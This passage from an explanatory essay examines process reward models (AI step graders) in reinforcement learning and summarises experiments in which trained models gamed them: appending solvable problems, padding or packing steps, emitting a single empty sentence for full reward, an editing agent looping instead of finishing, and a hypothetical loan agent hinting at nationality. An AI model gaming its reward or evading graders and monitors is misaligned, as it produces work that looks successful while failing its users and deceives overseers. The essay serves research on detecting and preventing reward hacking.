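| One reference answer shown to the verifier | 66.4 |
| 16 verifications, majority vote on each step | 67.5 |

The team explains the last two rows by suggesting that a verifier that sees the answer anchors on it, approving flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejecting sound ones when it's wrong. This is plausible, and such behavior would resemble outcome bias in people, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Seeing the answer still gave better labels than a single verification without it. The team reports no version that combined the reference answer with 16 votes, so the extra votes may explain the 1.1-point difference.

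Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels matched the majority vote on 89% of steps and a single verification on 76%. If the verifier's mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 16 verdicts, each right 76% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the verifier often repeats its mistakes when it rechecks a step, and voting can't remove repeated mistakes.

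A verifier's own training can still depend on outcomes. Cui and colleagues observed in early 2025 that training for the leading models relied mainly on rewards for checkable results. If a model became good at mathematics this way, its ability to check a step may come from training on final answers. It may still judge a step without relying on the result, just as a human mathematician who learned partly by getting answers wrong can reject the division by *x*.

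Outcomes can also enter through the way a developer uses the grader. In the main training experiment with *ScalePRM*, the grader assessed each step and then decided whether the final answer was correct, and only that last verdict became the policy's reward. The reward was still a judgment of the outcome, even though no answer key was involved.

### Choosing a grader by its results

A developer who keeps outcomes out of the labels may bring them back when choosing which grader to use. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate step graders by their effect on what the policy learns. This is practical, since a grader is usually meant to improve the policy. But if developers measure improvement by how many more answers the policy gets right, they are selecting graders by outcomes.

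Choosing a grader by the outcomes of the policy it trains can lead to a different choice than step labels would suggest. Rahman and colleagues trained one grader that gave only verdicts and another that also wrote out its reasons. The verdict-only grader was slightly better at finding errors, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7, but the grader that gave reasons produced a policy that solved more problems, 47.4% against 44.1%. The team therefore called the grader that gave reasons the more effective reward model.

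Zhang and colleagues think this kind of selection has already changed graders. In four publicly available ones, the final step, which usually contains the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. They attribute this to developers tuning graders to pick solutions with right answers. However, at least three of the four were originally trained using rollouts or final answers, which could explain the pattern without any selection.

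Selecting a grader by its results passes on far less information about outcomes than training does. Picking one of 20 graders conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. PRIME's main run used up to 600,000 right-or-wrong results, from four solutions to each of 150,000 problems.

Even a few bits can do harm if the measure of success has a loophole. Suppose a developer working on the loan task trains 20 graders, and one of them misses hints at nationality in the summaries. The policy averages a reward of about 0.4 with the other 19 graders, but with this one it learns to hint and gets close to 1. A developer who looks only at the reward will keep the grader that misses the hints.

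### Two kinds of inheritance

The inheritance argument conflates two ways outcomes can affect a grader. In *statistical inheritance*, the grader has learned from past results what successful steps tend to look like. In *causal inheritance*, the results of the policy's own steps change the reward it gets for taking them.

| Type of grader | Have past results shaped its standards? | Do the policy's own results affect its reward? |
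|---|---|---|
| Trained once on another model's rollouts, then frozen | Yes | No |
| AI judge with a rubric, frozen | Probably, through its own training | No |
| Scores each new step by running completions from it | Yes | Yes, through the simulated results |
| Updated on the policy's results, as in PRIME | Yes | Yes, directly and after each update |
| Chosen because its policy got good results | Yes | Yes, each time the developer chooses |

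Causal inheritance makes multi-step reward hacking possible again. Suppose the agent in the loan task tries a new way of hinting at nationality in its summary, and the hint leads to a high reward. A frozen grader that was never trained on such hints will not raise its score for the summary, however well the loan decision turns out. But if the developer updates the grader on the agent's results, the next version will rate summaries with the hint higher because they led to high rewards. The agent then learns to include the hint, the first step of the hack, because of its effect on the outcome. The same would happen under ordinary reinforcement learning, but one update sooner.

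Updating on results is also routine for agents. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the first grader learns from the starting policy's attempts at a task, and training continues for three rounds.

Freezing the grader protects against this only if the grader rates the step itself. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the frozen model made the loan decision instead of rating the step, and reward hacking returned. Freezing also doesn't help if training credits early steps with the ratings of later ones.

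Statistical inheritance can still pass on an old hack. If a grader's training data came from an agent that had already learned to hint at nationality, and the reward had favoured those decisions, the grader would score hints highly from the start. A developer can check the data for this before the new policy exists. With causal inheritance, the policy keeps producing new data, including tricks that nobody has thought to look for.

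The second premise of the inheritance argument is therefore close to true, and the third is too strong. Nearly every AI grader has learned something from outcomes, but so has every experienced human rater. The safety case depends on whether new results from the policy in training can affect its reward.

### What an outcome-free grader would cost

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* comes closer than most methods to a grader with no outcomes in it. It uses neither step labels nor final answers. The method marks the steps of a solution as correct up to some point and the next one as wrong, then measures how probable a language model finds those marks. Suppose the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.4 after the second and 0.7 after the third:

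| Possible verdict | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 is the first error | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 is the first error | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Step 3 is the first error | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.11 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.25 |

Step 2 is the most plausible first error. The method scores several solutions together, so that the marks on one can inform the marks on the next, and trains a grader to choose the marks with the best joint score. The team had to correct the joint score because it tended to be misleadingly high when every solution had its error in the same place.

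The grader was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error in a solution than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight high-end chips, compared with 4.25 hours for a grader trained on human labels for the same solutions. The extra computing time is small, and the training required no human labels.

Even so, the grader's standards come from the language model. The team notes that this model's later training included no step-level correctness labels, but that training may still have included final answers. The text that language models first learn from is also full of outcomes, because textbooks print the proofs that worked. Removing all influence of outcomes from a grader would remove most of what it knows.

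A more realistic goal is a grader that the policy's own results never influence, but this has drawbacks. When the policy changes, the developer can't update the grader by checking answers and has to get new step labels from people or judges. Labelling the 600,000 solutions in PRIME's main run by the *ScalePRM* method would take 9.6 million verifications. The developer also has to choose between graders by testing them against blind human step labels, and may end up with one that trains a less capable policy.

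Keeping outcomes out of a grader's training would hurt its judgments of progress most. A grader can check whether a log file supports an agent's claim without knowing how the investigation ends. But to judge whether opening that log was a good use of time, it needs some information about how investigations tend to turn out. A developer could supply this from finished projects whose results people have checked for cheating, then freeze the grader before the agent's training begins. The grader's forecasts would get worse as the agent took on work unlike those projects, and the developer would need a new set of checked results before updating it.

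## What happens when a model is trained against an AI step grader

A frozen grader keeps the policy's own results out of the reward, but it also leaves the policy with a fixed set of mistakes to exploit. According to the relocation argument, an AI step grader therefore moves gaming instead of ending it:

1. Every step grader gives high scores to some bad steps.
2. Training reinforces any step that scores well, whatever the reason for the score.
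3. Some of those bad steps are easier for the policy to produce than good ones.
4. Training therefore pushes the policy towards them, and it games the grader where it would otherwise have gamed the outcome.

Even the best judge in AgentProcessBench mislabelled almost one step in five. A more accurate grader could still fail during training, because training changes the steps it has to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can predict well on the data it learned from and still be wrong about what the trained policy writes. Developers rarely test for this. According to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), the usual tests measure whether a grader can locate errors or rank sound solutions above flawed ones, but they don't include solutions that a model has optimized to raise the grader's score.

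The third premise depends on the task. Suppose a grader approves every correct solution and also 60% of one kind of impressive filler. A policy that can solve 20% of its problems would get three times as much reward from filler as from real attempts, but if it could solve 90%, it would get more reward from real attempts. Gaming should therefore be most common on tasks that are too hard for the policy, which are also where developers most want step ratings to help.

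Gaming a step grader may be less dangerous than gaming an outcome measure. An agent trained on outcomes can gain by tampering with whatever the developers measure, while an agent trained on a frozen grader's scores for its text gains by writing text that scores well. The failures below wasted computing time and harmed nobody, although the tasks gave the models little opportunity to cause harm.

### Appending, padding and packing

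Rahman and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on 17,000 problems, using the step graders they had built without answer keys. The model learned a different way to exploit each method of turning the graders' verdicts into a reward.

In the simplest version, the reward was the grader's final verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The grader judged the appended problem and gave full marks. With both of the team's step graders, which judged the steps before giving a final verdict, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates (rounds of training), and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Training with a grader that judged only the answer also collapsed, but not until around update 400.

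The fix was to give a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. A program can check these format rules without relying on the grader's judgment.

Another version also rewarded the share of steps that the grader marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

A failed solution with ten steps, two of them wrong, earns 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32. Adding 20 trivial correct steps raises the reward to 0.4 × 28/30 = 0.37, though the solution still fails. The model learned to pad its solutions. One problem that took it 19 steps at update 80 took 39 at update 270, because it had begun to split simple additions into several calculations. Padding also appeared under a scheme that reinforced a step only if the verdict on it agreed with the verdict on the whole solution. The grader did poorly on the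 longer solutions and flagged few of their steps, so the scheme had little to select.

The opposite happened when the reward for each correct step was 1 divided by the number of steps. Ten correct steps earn 0.10 each and still add up to 1, but this method subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward. If that average is 0.08, ten correct steps total 10 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.2, while one correct step gets 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The model began putting its entire solution into a single step.

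Rahman and colleagues penalized the number of steps to counter padding and packing. Such a penalty has to suit the reward formula, because some formulas favor more steps and others favor fewer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a common formula in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the grader's probability that the step is correct, which is never above zero. If the grader is 95% sure of every step, a 19-step solution scores −0.97 in total and a 39-step solution scores −2.00, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer steps.

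With the format rules in place, training on the grader's final verdicts worked well. The model solved 47.4% of problems across six tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on the true answers. Rewards assigned by coin toss produced no improvement, so training alone does not explain the gain. On three of the tests, reinforcing steps selectively did better still, scoring 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for final verdicts and 38% for true answers. So relocation is avoidable, at least in mathematics. But judging by the training reward alone, the team would have thought that training had succeeded. It could tell that something had gone wrong because it had test problems with known answers.

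### Full marks for saying nothing

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The only reward was a step grader's score. They did this with two publicly available graders.

The Skywork grader estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was the grader's estimate after the last step. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3% to 4%. To find out what the trained model had learned, the team took its solutions to problems from a later year and had another model reword them without changing the mathematics.

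| Solutions to the later year's problems | Average score from the Skywork grader |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because elaborate mathematics can be wrong however it is worded.

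The Qwen grader looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score of any step. The reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 updates, though none of the model's answers were correct. The model had learned to write one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This sentence contains no error, so a grader that checks only validity does not mark it down. A reward for progress would have given it about zero, as with the restatement of *x*³ = 4*x*.

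These experiments were close to a worst case. A model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so genuine attempts to solve them earned very little reward. Rahman and colleagues started from a larger model that had first been trained to imitate 113,000 worked solutions, and it could solve or nearly solve most of their problems. The contrast fits the third premise, though the two studies also used different graders and reward formulas.

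### Agents that keep looking and never finish

Longer tasks allow gaming in which each step is sensible by itself. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers. Each task was to choose shots, put them in order, trim them to length, or add sound and transitions to a rough version (Fine Cut). Fine Cut took the untrained agent 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the other tasks. The agent trained on 716 tasks from 43 films and was tested on 81 tasks from six other films.

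The outcome reward scored the finished product by comparing it with the released trailer, by having an AI judge assess it, or both. For the process reward, a different AI model read the history and the tool's response at each turn and scored the agent's action. One training version kept the process reward's weight at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and used only the outcome reward for the last 20.

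| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and fading process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent looked at more footage, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, all of which were reasonable for the grader to reward. But it kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or time, and often didn't deliver a trailer. Its score for choosing shots fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482, just above the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot.

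This can happen without any single turn being a mistake. One more look at the footage is nearly always reasonable, so a grader that scores turns one by one may not penalize even the hundredth look.

Fading out the process reward avoided most of the damage. On the three shorter task types, it averaged 0.568, against 0.559 for outcome-only training, a difference too small to favor either method. It did better on Fine Cut, with 0.293 against 0.201. An outcome reward treats every turn in a run alike, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent learned less from it on Fine Cut because runs there mix good and bad turns. The grader marked 36% of the untrained agent's Fine Cut turns as harmful, compared with 9% to 12% on the other task types.

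Fading has two drawbacks as a repair. Zhao and colleagues picked the interval after watching the outcome reward fall in the run with the fixed weight, so they needed a trustworthy measure of outcomes to decide when to fade out the grader's reward. And from update 30 onwards the agent learned from outcomes alone, which brings back the incentives that process supervision is supposed to remove.

### Critiques that repeat themselves

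In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique two answers to a request and pick the better one. Rewarding only the pick trains a model poorly, because guessing is right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly, and one small model did so in 44%. The team therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human critique of the same answers, as measured by another AI model.

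At first the reward depended on how many of the human's points the critique covered, and the model learned to make far too many points. The team then switched to a measure that also penalises unnecessary points. Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became extremely long. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The team gives no figures for this, but the pattern is the same as in the video-editing runs.

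The fix was to instruct the model that measures the overlap to check first whether a critique repeats the same argument. This closes only this loophole, which somebody had to notice by reading the critiques. A second, more general safeguard gave the model being trained no process reward if it picked the wrong answer, since a wrong pick nearly always came with a bad critique. On held-out comparisons, accuracy was 71.3% without the process reward, 73.0% with it and 73.8% with both the process reward and the second safeguard. Because this safeguard makes the reward for the reasoning depend on the result, it is better suited to developers who want accuracy than to those who want to keep outcomes out of the reward.

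### Scores that depend on recorded evidence

All these graders made a subjective judgment of a text. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) replaces that judgment with programs that compare an agent's claims with the record of what it did. If the agent cites a passage, a program checks that the passage is in the source. If the agent claims that its code passed a test, a program reruns the test. Other programs recalculate equations and recrop images. Rewriting the surrounding text, even to make it more persuasive, does not change the score.

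The team trained a four-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The results in the two rows marked with an asterisk rely on HotpotQA's list of the facts needed for each answer, which developers wouldn't normally have.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.78% |
| Process reward only* | 47.27% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.73% |
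| Outcome reward and an AI judge's step scores | 58.28% |
| Outcome reward and evidence checks | 60.18% |
| Outcome reward and process reward* | 61.40% |

The evidence checks did better than the AI judge here, and also in programming and written mathematics. The judge did slightly better on mathematics problems with pictures, 35.20% against 34.54%. A program can confirm that the agent cropped the part of the picture it claims to have cropped, but not that the agent understood what that part showed.

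Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a passed check establishes only the property it tests, so an agent could pass by quoting a real but irrelevant passage. The second row of the table shows that such checks achieve little alone. Rewarding the agent for finding the right facts, with no reward for the answer, left it barely better than before training. The experiment measured accuracy rather than gaming, so it doesn't show how well the checks would work if a model trained for long enough to exploit loopholes in them.

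Xu and colleagues trained on outcomes alone for the first 50 updates and then added the process reward, the reverse of the order that worked for the video editors. Nobody has compared the two orders on the same task, so it isn't known whether the order matters.

### Grading the grader

A developer can also have a second AI model check the grader's work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built such a system for written proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. A *verifier* reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions and 0 for a fatal error. In training, its reward was

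1 − |its score − the expert's score|

This formula doesn't depend on the list of flaws. If an expert gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by answering 0 and inventing a flaw. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a *meta-verifier* on those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score with an invented flaw earned nothing.

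The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those quality figures, and the verifier had been trained partly on its ratings, so the figures would also have risen if the verifier had learned to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes.

The finished proofs are better evidence. Shao and colleagues trained a model for a long time to write proofs, using an AI verifier's score as the reward. Mathematicians who had no part in the reward then marked the model's best work. They found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

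The team says a second grader can be more reliable than the first because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. This let the system produce its own labels for new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. If enough analyses with confirmed flaws agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no flaw survived the checks, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced those of human experts, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

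However, the meta-verifier protects only against flaws that the verifier invents. A policy that games its grader needs flaws that the verifier misses, and those never reach the meta-verifier. A proof with a missed flaw gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to approve similar proofs. The protection against missed flaws comes from repetition. In the hardest tests, a proof had to pass 64 separate analyses to count as finished. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. Repetition doesn't help with a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects.

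Checking isn't always easier, either. Wang and colleagues asked three AI models whether 49 critiques were correct, and the models were right 73%, 49% and 27% of the time. When the models instead compared the critiques with the main points of human ones, the figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The human reference made checking more reliable in that study, but a grader for an open-ended research step would rarely have one.

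### Whether a second grader ends the regress

If the second grader also makes mistakes, it seems to need a third, and so on. How far this helps depends on whether the graders make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of bad steps pass one grader. If training tries 100 different bad steps, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If a second, independent grader stops four in five of the bad steps that get past the first, only 1% pass both. The chance that at least one of 100 bad steps passes both then falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table shows this chance with more graders of the same kind.

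| Graders | Bad steps that pass them all | Chance that one passes in 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 4% | 33% |

Each new grader offsets a fivefold increase in the number of tries. Adding graders is therefore a good way to limit wrong approvals in a short search but a poor one in a long training run. PRIME's main run produced 600,000 solutions. If each contained one new bad step, it would take eight such graders to bring the expected number of wrong approvals below one.

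A second grader that approves everything the first one approves adds no protection, because 5% of bad steps still pass and the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds stays at 99%. If half of the first grader's wrong approvals fall into a blind spot that all the graders share, at least 2.5% of bad steps always pass. The chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is then at least 92%, however many graders the developer adds.

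These figures somewhat overstate the danger from random errors, because one wrong approval does little harm unless the grader approves similar steps again, as happens with a shared blind spot.

Rahman and colleagues saw an extreme case of shared errors in an experiment with no separate grader, where they rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 solutions. This worked about as well as training on true answers for a while, but training collapsed after 150 updates because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The policy is also a poor additional grader of its own work. When Shao and colleagues first asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws.

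Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining graders with different weaknesses, though they didn't test this. Their two graders reacted differently to damaged solutions. When the team inserted an invented assumption, the Qwen grader lowered its score by 0.78 on average, and a larger version of the Skywork grader by 0.15. When the team removed the question, Skywork lowered its score by 0.20 and Qwen by 0.07. The combination would probably have stopped the one-sentence answer, since that sentence does little to raise Skywork's estimate of the chance of success. But graders that score prepared examples differently might not continue to do so on what a policy learns to write.

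Experiments with penalties from *monitors*, models used to detect cheating during training, also suggest that independent errors matter more than accuracy measured before training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. No method it tested fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

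### Human audits and shorter searches

Human audits can also end the regress. They cost too much to supply the reward, but a developer needs far fewer of them to check whether the reward still tracks the quality of the work. If a trick appears in a share *h* of the policy's runs, an auditor who reads *m* runs at random has a 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵐ chance of seeing it at least once. In the video-editing experiment, 44.1% of runs stopped before finishing, so an auditor who read five random runs would have had about a 95% chance of seeing the problem. For a trick that appears in 1% of runs, the auditor would need to read about 300 to have the same chance.

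An audit only works if the auditor recognises the trick. Padding, repetition and empty answers are obvious, but a convincing argument with a subtle flaw is harder to catch, and it can get the same score as an empty one-sentence answer. Audits therefore work best against crude gaming, which is what most of these experiments produced. The models were small, and more capable ones may find errors that both the grader and people miss.

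Audits also have to continue as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues trained a grader to predict how well a critique would match a human one, so that they could score critiques of answers that had no human critique. When they froze this grader, its accuracy declined steadily during training. It stayed accurate when they kept updating it by comparing the policy's latest critiques with human ones. The updates added 17% to 26% to the training time. The human critiques came from an existing stock, so the updates applied existing human judgment to new material but added no new human judgment.

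Finally, a developer can give the policy less opportunity to search by using the step grader only to pick the best of a few attempts, instead of training against it. If the grader passes 5% of bad steps, the chance that at least one of eight bad attempts passes is 34%, compared with 99% for a hundred. Picking an attempt also doesn't update the policy, so the policy can't get better at finding bad steps that pass. Lightman and colleagues used their grader to choose among attempts in this way.

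Developers can limit the search during training by stopping early or by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. Rahman and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind, and their model still learned to append, pad and pack. To stop early, developers need to know when the grader stops helping, and the process reward may not show this. In the video-editing runs, the grader was useful for about the first 20 updates and harmful after 30, but there was no sign of the change in the process reward.
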